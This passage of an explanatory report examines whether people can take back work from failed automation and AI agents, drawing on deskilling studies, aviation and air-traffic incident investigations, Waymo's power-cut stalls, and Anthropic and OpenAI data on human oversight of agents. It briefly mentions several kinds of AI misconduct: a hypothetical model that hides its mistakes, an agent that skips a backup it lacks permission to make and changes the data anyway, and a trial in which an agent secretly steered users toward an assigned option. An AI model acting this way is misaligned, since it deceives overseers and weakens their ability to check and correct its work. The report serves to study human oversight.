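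The task also differs greatly from most agent work. Spotting a growth is a brief visual judgement that the doctor repeats many times a day, and the doctor controls the instrument throughout. If such limited exposure to AI did reduce unaided performance within three months, handing over whole projects could plausibly reduce it more. The result can't show how much more, because it concerns attention to an image, not the ability to plan and diagnose.

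### Programmers and students who learn with AI

Researchers know more about what people fail to learn, because they can randomly assign newcomers to work with or without AI and then give everyone the same test. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Most had been programming for at least four years.

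The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half could ask an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to figures from Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

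The largest gap was in the questions on finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from this. Fan describes a similar idea from learning research, "desirable difficulties". Recalling something, checking one's work and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer, so an assistant that removes this effort also removes some of the learning.

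Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
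| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who asked questions to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better, and still finished in reasonable time. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who ask how code works may already be more curious or more able, so the table doesn't show that asking such questions would raise another person's score.

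Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents don't have to think through a series of questions. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their quiz came straight after the tasks and covered a library that the programmers had used for at most 35 minutes. It measured what the programmers failed to learn, not the skills they already had. For a company, the result matters most when an agent chooses a tool that none of its engineers know. The engineer who later takes over may have watched the agent use that tool for weeks but learned very little about finding faults in it.

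*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high-school students, on what happens when AI access ends. Teachers first reviewed a mathematics topic, as The Hechinger Report describes. Whole classrooms were then randomly assigned to practise it with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version given instructions designed to protect learning, or with neither. The students then took a test without AI. The experiment had four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic.

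Students with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group during practice but 17% lower on the test. Those with the protective version, which gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127% higher during practice and showed no detectable deficit on the test. The hints may not have prevented all harm, but the result suggests that a tool's design can change how much people learn from using it.

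The 17% in this experiment is a relative reduction in grades, while the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was 17 percentage points, so the two figures don't measure the same amount of harm. The school experiment compared chatbot users with students who practised without AI. It shows that the chatbot users gained less from practice, not that they became worse at mathematics, although reports sometimes describe the result as students losing their skills.

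Most experiments of this kind end within hours or days. Fan describes a longer one by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) uses years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9%.

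FutureEd reports that students' odds of answering a word problem correctly on supervised tests fell by about 25%, while their results on graph problems did not decline. A general decline in mathematics, such as one caused by the pandemic, should have affected both. Students also answered more word problems correctly when nobody supervised them, which is consistent with AI use. However, the records don't confirm that any particular student used AI, and something else could have affected only word problems.

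### When AI use teaches

Some people learn more with AI than without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Everyone took tests without AI immediately afterward and a week later. According to Fan, the experiment had 211 participants, and AI access raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A smaller gain remained after a week.

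Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which may explain why they learned more. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. As in the Trio experiment, students chose how to use AI, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

Fan also describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who decided how the 968 participants would use AI. The participants practised responding with empathy, and the AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that a tutoring model called LearnLM helped students in British classrooms correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. The model had been given both precise questions and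 checked explanations of the likely mistakes. The trial measured immediate success rather than lasting gains.

These findings rule out a general claim that using AI makes people less able. They are less reassuring about long-horizon agents, because the favourable results come from people who did much of the thinking themselves and had AI explain, question or correct them. People who use long-horizon agents usually want finished work, not to learn how to do it. When an agent works alone for nine hours, its user does none of that thinking unless they go through the work afterwards. An engineer could ask the agent to explain its design and then try to change part of it unaided, but this uses up some of the time the agent saved.

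Prior knowledge may matter too. Lehmann (2024) found in *AI Meets the Classroom* that language models widened the gap between students who already knew a lot and those who knew little. If the same happens at work, experts could keep learning from agents while newcomers fall further behind, and a company would have fewer people able to take over from agents as its experts retire.

### What workers say about their own skills

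Researchers can seldom take tools away from people in real jobs to test their skills, but they can interview them. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters used it to write job descriptions, draft interview questions and summarise conversations with candidates. They described a loss of expertise in recruiting and in deciding when to use AI, which was worst among junior staff. Some of the juniors had started work only one or two years earlier, so they may never have acquired the expertise rather than lost it.

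These are perceptions, and nobody measured what the recruiters could do without AI. Surati and colleagues found 19 of their 22 participants by messaging 560 people, so recruiters with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The researchers also worded their questions to make deskilling seem normal, to help people speak honestly, but this may have made some participants readier to report it.

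Junior software developers gave similar accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026). Most said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, the juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, but still asked about project conventions, business rules and system design. The conversations they still have could help them take over an agent's work, because they pass on information that the agent's trajectory often lacks, but they do not replace practice in finding faults.

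People can misjudge their own learning in either direction. The school students who used AI in Bastani's experiment overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In the Trio experiment, programmers without AI reported learning more, and they also scored higher on the quiz. A company should therefore not treat an engineer's confidence or worry as evidence of whether they could take over.

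### Strength of evidence and the missing experiment

The studies differ greatly in how well they can identify a cause. The table puts the strongest designs first.

| Study | People | Basis for a causal claim | Effect it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School students | Random assignment of the type of AI, or none | Acquiring skill |
| Shen and Tamkin; Contractor and Reyes | Programmers new to a library; undergraduates | Random assignment of AI access | Acquiring skill |
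| Rismanchian and colleagues | Students on a mathematics platform | Change over time in two types of problem | Acquiring skill |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | Change over time with no comparison group | Losing skill, or attention |
| Casner and colleagues; Ebbatson and colleagues | Airline pilots | Differences between tasks or pilots | Losing skill |
| Surati and colleagues | Recruiters | Participants' own explanations | Losing or not acquiring skill |

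Bastani's experiment comes first because the researchers randomly assigned both access to the tool and its design. When grading the evidence, Fan distinguishes experiments that randomized design from those that randomized only access, and notes that even the former did not control how much thinking each student did. The results are consistent with the common claim that learning depends on who does the thinking, but no experiment in Fan's review has established it.

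The studies with the strongest designs tested people who were still learning, while the studies of experts provide the weakest evidence of causation. Fan finds a similar split between kinds of data. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, but these records show how people use AI, not what they can do without it. Learning experiments measure unaided ability, but mostly in students and novices.

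None of these studies measures experts after long use of AI agents. The pilots had used automation for most of their careers, but that automation flew an aircraft along a programmed route. The doctors had used an image-recognition system for three months. The programmers had used a chat assistant for up to 35 minutes, on a library new to them. The studies therefore don't establish that agents have already eroded experts' ability to take over, or that experts will keep it.

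An experiment could settle much of this by testing experienced engineers without AI and then randomly assigning half of them to delegate a type of work to agents for six months. The others would continue to do that work themselves. A second test without AI would give the effect of delegation as

effect = ΔK with agents − ΔK without agents.

Subtracting the second group's change would remove the effect of anything common to both groups, such as an easier second test. The researchers could then give both groups the same week of retraining to see how much of any loss could be reversed quickly. The tests should include a task that an agent has left unfinished, since someone might write good code from scratch but be unable to diagnose a fault in someone else's program.

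Keeping the comparison group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a more explicit warning, about a quarter still did, in sessions that lasted little more than an hour.

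## Investigations of incidents in which control returned to people

Outside experiments, experts have had to take over from failed automation without warning, and investigators have reconstructed some of these incidents in detail. Two of the best-documented cases happened in airliner cockpits, where a few people had to save one aircraft. In two others, an air traffic system and a fleet of driverless taxis returned work to people faster than they could do it.

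### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit and the autopilot flying at 35,000 feet. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes what followed almost second by second.

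Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. While correcting a roll to the right, he also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed.

The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The copilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

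The copilots noticed early that something was wrong with the speeds, and one of them said so 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a switch to a control mode with fewer protections. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thinks could make a crew fear flying too fast. The computers had changed mode because a monitor designed for events such as icing of several probes had triggered. This was a strong clue to the cause, but the crew got no message about it. An agent could similarly hand back work with a list of 12 failed tests and no mention of the expired password that caused them all.

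Other signals were confusing too. A different warning tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The stall warning depended on a valid measurement of the wings' angle to the air, and it stopped when the aircraft was flying so abnormally that the computers rejected the measurement. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring it back. The captain had entered the cockpit just before the warning first stopped. He had more flying hours than either copilot but had not seen the previous 90 seconds.

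The copilot in the left-hand seat tried to help the pilot flying the aircraft by switching that pilot's display to another source of speed data. The original source was about to become valid again, so the switch prolonged the period in which the flying pilot had no reliable speed reading.

The original fault was fairly mild. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds and recovered before the continuous stall warning began. In BEA's simulation, with nobody touching the controls, the aircraft rolled gradually and its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. In the Boeing 747 accident that Strauch described, the autopilot returned control when the aircraft was about to dive. In this accident, the aircraft was still easy to save when the pilots took over, and their first actions created the emergency.

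All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeeds in a simulator during the latest training season. In that exercise, no messages appeared on the fault screen, whereas the real fault produced a long list. BEA suggests that this difference may explain why the crew didn't connect the problem with the procedure for it. It also attributes the violent first movements of the controls to surprise, made worse by a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude.

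The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, so he was flying regularly. But pilots normally leave cruise flight to the autopilot, and Casner's encouraging results on hand flying came mainly from arrivals and approaches, which airline pilots have more chances to fly by hand.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines broke apart. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) that debris struck the left wing and fuselage and damaged electrical, hydraulic and other systems. The crew completed the required actions for what the bureau calls a "multitude of system failures", returned to Singapore and landed safely.

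The physical damage to the A380 was far worse than in the Air France accident, so the severity of a fault is a poor guide to how well people will take over. The biggest difference was probably time. The A380 stayed controllable long enough for its crew to deal with the failures before landing. The Air France copilots had less than a minute between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and they spent much of it making the problem worse.

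The Qantas crew also had better information about the original fault. They heard two loud bangs and soon saw indications that the No. 2 engine had failed, according to the bureau's summary, reprinted in Centre for Aviation's *ATSB*. They still had to find out what else the debris had damaged, but they could relate the later messages to a physical event. The Air France copilots saw a list of faults with no visible common cause.

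The Qantas crew could apply what they had practised more readily than the Air France crew could. An airliner's designers anticipate many individual failures and specify what the crew should do about each. The Qantas crew could work through these actions even though the combination of failures was extraordinary. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* (2010) reports that the bureau drew attention to their thorough and systematic approach in its preliminary findings. The Air France crew also had a procedure, but they first had to recognise that it applied, while one of them was flying by hand in conditions for which he had little training.

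The Qantas aircraft had five flight crew on board, while only two pilots were in the Air France cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. More people can divide the work of flying, checking and diagnosing, but they need to agree on who does what. On Air France 447, the captain had not explicitly named his replacement in front of both copilots. The less experienced copilot was flying and was implicitly in charge, yet his colleague gradually took the lead. At one point the colleague took over the controls without saying so, and the less experienced copilot silently took them back almost at once.

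A comparison of two flights can't show which advantage mattered most, because the Qantas crew had several at once. It does suggest that a person taking work back from an agent may cope with a great deal of damage if the work can wait, the original fault is clear and there is a known response to each part of the problem. Agent work can often wait, but it rarely comes with known responses, because nobody has written a checklist for a research project that an agent has taken in its own direction.

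### Takeovers that end quietly

Investigators choose events because they were severe, so their reports give a distorted picture of takeovers in general. In its investigation of Air France 447, BEA also examined 13 comparable events in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. If it had looked only at the crash, it might have concluded that the crew crashed because they didn't identify the fault and follow the procedure.

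The autopilot disconnected in all 13 incidents. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and the records contain no sign that any crew applied the procedure's memorised first actions. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and every crew later got the autopilot back. Apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The pilots either concentrated on keeping the aircraft level or descended to where they had more room to manoeuvre.

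Crews who came through safely also often failed to diagnose the fault. Air France 447 differed in its sustained climb. The 13 events suggest that a person taking over from an agent can sometimes keep a task in a safe state before understanding why the agent failed, provided that they know what the safe state is and do little else.

The 13 successes and one disaster are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the true number of uneventful takeovers is unknown. BEA left out a 2003 A330 flight in which both pilots reacted with large control movements, because it had no report from the crew. Other crews whose airspeed readings returned after a few seconds may never have reported the problem. A company that writes reports only about failed handbacks from agents will not know its own failure rate either.

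Hindsight also makes it hard to understand why the pilots ignored the stall warning, because readers already know the aircraft was stalling. BEA found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in similar events considered it surprising and irrelevant. The copilots had a few seconds to interpret a changing set of displays, whereas BEA's investigators could study about 1,300 recorded parameters for as long as they liked.

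Even with those records, BEA doesn't choose between several explanations for why the copilot kept the nose up, including his earlier wish to climb above the clouds, mental overload and a focus on controlling the roll. The report supports better training but doesn't show that it would have saved this aircraft, because nobody can rerun the flight with a crew who had practised more at high altitude.

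### Flight plans processed by hand

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK's air traffic system handed back work that was much more routine. Airlines file a plan for each flight, and a computer at NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the country, extracts the part of the route that controllers need. That morning the computer received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

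The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what went wrong. The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and chose one coded DVL. The code was meant to refer to Deauville in France, but the airline's original plan also used it for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software stopped processing plans so that it wouldn't send false data to controllers. A backup computer running the same software took over, processed the same plan, and stopped too. Both failed within about 20 seconds.

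Staff then had to enter plans by hand, as they normally did for the few that the computer rejected. The main control centre had seven terminals for this. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter complete plans. At busy times the computer typically handled about 800 plans an hour, while people could handle about 60.

These rates show how badly the fallback failed the capacity condition. With seven terminals and 60 plans an hour, each plan occupied one terminal for seven minutes. If every terminal needs one person, the normal busy load would require

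800 × 7/60 ≈ 93 people,

but only seven could work at once. If airlines had continued to file 800 plans an hour, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour. After four hours it would have reached 2,960 plans, enough to occupy all seven terminals for more than 49 hours even if no new plan arrived.

NATS avoided this by reducing the number of flights. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data when the computers stopped, but the data became less accurate as flights changed speed, route or height. Staff therefore mostly updated plans for aircraft already in the air, and NATS held others on the ground while engineers looked for the fault.

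| Local time | Time since the failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both computers stop processing plans |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | The engineer on site contacts a specialist on call at home |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | They agree that the specialist must come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | 3:58 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
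| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | Engineers speak to the software's manufacturer |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer tells them how to isolate the faulty plan |
| 13:00 | 4:28 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but the failure disrupted journeys for more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The human fallback kept the system safe but could not keep it running. An operator of agents should decide in advance whether it expects people to keep the system safe or to keep it running, because the two require very different numbers of people.

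The engineers' part of the takeover was also slow, partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue and stopped the computer again each time they restarted it. NATS's specialists knew each system in detail but did not fully understand how the two exchanged messages. The manufacturer did, and by its own estimate found the solution within 30 minutes of being asked. The engineers followed the rules for asking more senior people for help, so they did not call the manufacturer for over four hours. Poor documentation of how the systems connected and difficulty verifying the specialist's login were smaller obstacles.

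NATS estimated that processing 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire cost of a failure like this one, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors, and the review agreed that a full manual backup was not justified.

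Keeping a specialist on site at all times would have required another 102 engineers. NATS doubted that these engineers would stay expert, because its specialists learn the systems by working on projects and the extra engineers would spend much of their time waiting. Bainbridge's irony therefore applies even to people hired only as a fallback.

An earlier version of the software could have prevented nearly all of this. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version contained a check that would have sent the one impossible plan to staff and carried on with the rest. Staff would have had one more plan to enter by hand instead of hundreds an hour. The manufacturer had rewritten the software without that check in 2021. The Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers had already completed their report when NATS made the discovery, so they had to add it afterward.

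### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. At a dark signal, Waymo's driverless taxis stop and take turns with other vehicles. Sometimes a car also sends a person a request to confirm its choice. Waymo employs remote "fleet response" workers to handle these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

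Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited for answers in already congested streets. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in groups.

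*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, is less favourable. More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff and emergency workers, because the surge of requests also delayed answers on the emergency hotline.

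These accounts are compatible, since one gives the number of successful crossings and the other the number of cars that stalled, and a car could appear in both. Neither shows how many requests the cars made or how long they typically waited. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car.

A hypothetical example shows how a reasonable number of staff could have been far too small. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask one question every five hours, and each answer takes two minutes. Those 300 questions an hour keep ten people busy on average, so a company with 20 people on duty has twice the staff it needs. If a power cut then makes every car ask at once, the questions amount to 50 hours of work, and the last car waits two and a half hours for its answer, assuming no car asks again.

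Each question was probably easier than taking over a failed agent's work, since a remote worker who confirms that a car may cross is only approving a step. Even so, the fallback could not keep up. If a company's staff can approve agents' actions quickly on a normal day, that is therefore little evidence that they could do so when many agents meet the same obstacle, and even less evidence that they could take over the tasks.

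Stopping also turned out to be less safe for a fleet than for a single car, because hundreds of stationary cars can block a city's emergency services. Paused agents may have the same problem. One that has reserved a file for editing may inconvenience a colleague, but 200 could prevent a company from changing its records.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and reports that they worked during smaller outages. It responded to the December failure by giving cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described a system for handling the most important problems first. Reducing the number of requests lightens people's workload but removes some human checks in the conditions that made the cars uncertain. Whether that is safer depends on how often people had corrected the cars,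 a figure missing from Waymo's account.

### One fault and many handbacks

On Air France 447, a single handback overwhelmed the crew. More pilots on the ground would not have helped, because the crew had too little time and understanding of the situation. In San Francisco, remote workers could probably have answered a request from any one car without much trouble, but they could not answer all of the cars in time. NATS had both problems at once, because its own specialists couldn't diagnose the fault and its staff couldn't process the hundreds of routine plans that came in each hour.

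A company that plans its staffing around average demand may be unprepared when AI agents hand back a difficult task or many tasks at once. It can test whether its people can take over a difficult task by giving them one. Preparing for many handbacks at once is harder, because they may share a cause that doesn't appear in records of ordinary days.

The 200 agents at the invented company from the earlier example together hand back an average of ten tasks an hour. If the failures are independent, the number of handbacks in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unrelated events. Twenty or more would then arrive in about one hour in 290. A manager who looked at several weeks of records might reasonably conclude that enough staff to handle 20 an hour would nearly always be sufficient.

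If a single fault stops all 200 agents once a year, the average rate rises only from 10 handbacks an hour to 10.02, but on that day the company receives ten times the number it had prepared for. Possible causes include a faulty software update, an expired password, a change to a program that all the agents use or an outage at the company that runs their model.

For these events, the capacity condition needs a deadline in place of an hourly rate:

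tasks stopped together × hours per handback ≤ people available × hours before harm.

If each of the 200 tasks takes one person two hours to pick up and all of them become harmful after eight hours, the company needs 50 people. With 20 people, it can save at most 80 tasks in time. Unless the other 120 can wait safely, the company should not run all 200 at once on systems that can fail together. These numbers also hold only if somebody has already decided which tasks come first. If people start with whichever alert arrived first, they may spend the eight hours on work that could have waited a week.

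But people may not have to pick up every task. When engineers at NATS isolated the faulty plan, the computer could process the others again, which achieved far more than typing plans in faster would have. A company whose agents all stopped because of an expired password should likewise send its best people to find the shared cause while others protect the most urgent tasks. This is difficult if each alert goes to a different person, because nobody sees enough of the broken tasks to notice the pattern.

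A shared fault is much harder to repair when it is in the agents themselves. If the company stops all 200 agents because it has found that their model hides its mistakes, it can't simply switch them back on. Each task then needs a person who can continue it without the model's help.

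## Observations of AI agents in use

People already intervene in agents' work many times a day, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often. These figures mostly count approvals, questions and interruptions, which a person can handle without being able to continue the work. There is less evidence about people taking over the work, and some of the best comes from the reasons people give for stopping an agent.

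### Approvals, questions and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It divides the work into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users were usually away from the work for less than a minute. Long turns were rare but getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

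Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is watching. An interruption shows that the user noticed something in that turn, but not how closely they followed the other 91% of turns.

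Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The table lists the most common causes and, in the last column, what each one required of the user.

| Why the user interrupted | Share | What the user had to know |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Something about the task that the agent had missed |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | What a reasonable pace or amount of work looks like |
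| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | How to do the rest |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | How to do that step |
| The requirements had changed | 5% | The new requirements |

In 14% of interruptions, users stopped the agent to continue by themselves. If beginners and experienced users interrupted for similar reasons, people took over in about 0.7% to 1.3% of turns. These takeovers suggest that people can carry on from an agent's work when they choose the moment. A handback is harder because it comes when the agent fails, often with the work in a state the person doesn't understand.

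Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Someone who decides whether refunds should wait in a queue learns part of the context they would need if the work were handed back to them, while someone who types in a password learns almost nothing.

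Even a choice between approaches may involve less judgement than it seems to. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned an AI agent an option to favour, and the people working with it chose that option 86% of the time. The percentage alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. But a user who mostly accepts the agent's preference could answer dozens of questions and still be unable to explain the design. (Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI companies' monitoring systems, use "handoff" for giving work to agents, the opposite direction from a handback.)

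Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while success on the most difficult tasks doubled. As the agents needed less help, users had fewer occasions to learn what the agents were doing.

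Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is encouraging for anyone planning a fallback, because it means most agent work can stop without immediate harm and a person can undo much of it. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 1,000 actions would contain eight of them, and the person taking over would have to identify them.

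Nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Users in those fields may be slower to notice that they should interrupt the agent.

### What developers know about the work they supervise

Counts of interruptions don't measure how well users understood the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues explored this by interviewing experienced developers about supervising coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the developers took shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). They also grew mentally distant from the code they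 had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

Both shortcuts are sensible while the agent is working well, but they can mislead a person who has to take over from it. Suppose an agent plans to back up a table of customer orders and then change its format. It lacks permission to make the backup, so it skips that step and changes the table anyway. The unit tests pass because they check only the new format. When the agent later fails, a developer who knows only the plan will try to restore a backup that doesn't exist.

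The interviews conflict less with Anthropic's figures than they first appear to, because a developer can notice an odd command and stop the agent without knowing the code well enough to repair it. Interviews cannot show how common these habits are or how many hours they would add to a takeover, but an operator could check its own staff for the weakness they describe.

The fallback could be someone other than the person who started the agent. In many software teams, a colleague reviews each change before it goes into the shared code, and learns something about the work by doing so. These reviewers are under growing pressure. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose output of code changes doubled. If a reviewer used to spend 20 minutes on each of 12 changes a week, the reviews took four hours. Twice as many changes would take eight hours, or the reviewer could spend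 ten minutes on each and understand less of it.

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at the company as of November 2026. They also quote a warning from Anthropic's safety documents that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A reviewer who approves a change without fully understanding it is a poor fallback, even though the record will list two people as responsible for the change.

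According to another Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Some of that waiting is harmless, as when an engineer goes home and answers in the morning. But the figure suggests that people set the pace of the work even on ordinary days, and work handed back to them would join the same queue as the agents' unanswered questions.

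### Help with longer tasks

Most of Claude Code's turns were short, so they are weak evidence of whether people can help with work that has gone on for hours. OpenAI reported more relevant data in September 2026. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People could evidently still help with work of that length.

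The report attributes these successes to "human steering" without breaking down the kinds of help involved. It counts a developer who reminded the agent where to find a file the same as one who spent an hour rewriting its code, and in either case the agent may have kept the task afterwards. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can correct an agent's work on long tasks, but weak evidence that they can take those tasks over.

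It also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it can't show how often intervention works. If agents attempted 100 long tasks and 40 succeeded, 22 of them with human help, the published statement, "over half", would be true. If people had also intervened in 50 of the 60 failures, 22 of the 72 tasks with human help would have succeeded, or 31%. If they had intervened in only five failures, the figure would be 22 of 27, or 81%. An operator that wants to know whether its people can rescue failing work also needs to record the interventions that fail.

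People sometimes have to help after the agent appears to have finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. This kind of handback comes without an alert, so the mistakes go unnoticed until someone reads the work carefully enough to see them.

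By October, OpenAI's agents needed less help, but the improvement was uneven. The table shows the share of tasks they completed on their own, based on figures from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
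| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March may be due to researchers changing which tasks they give to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

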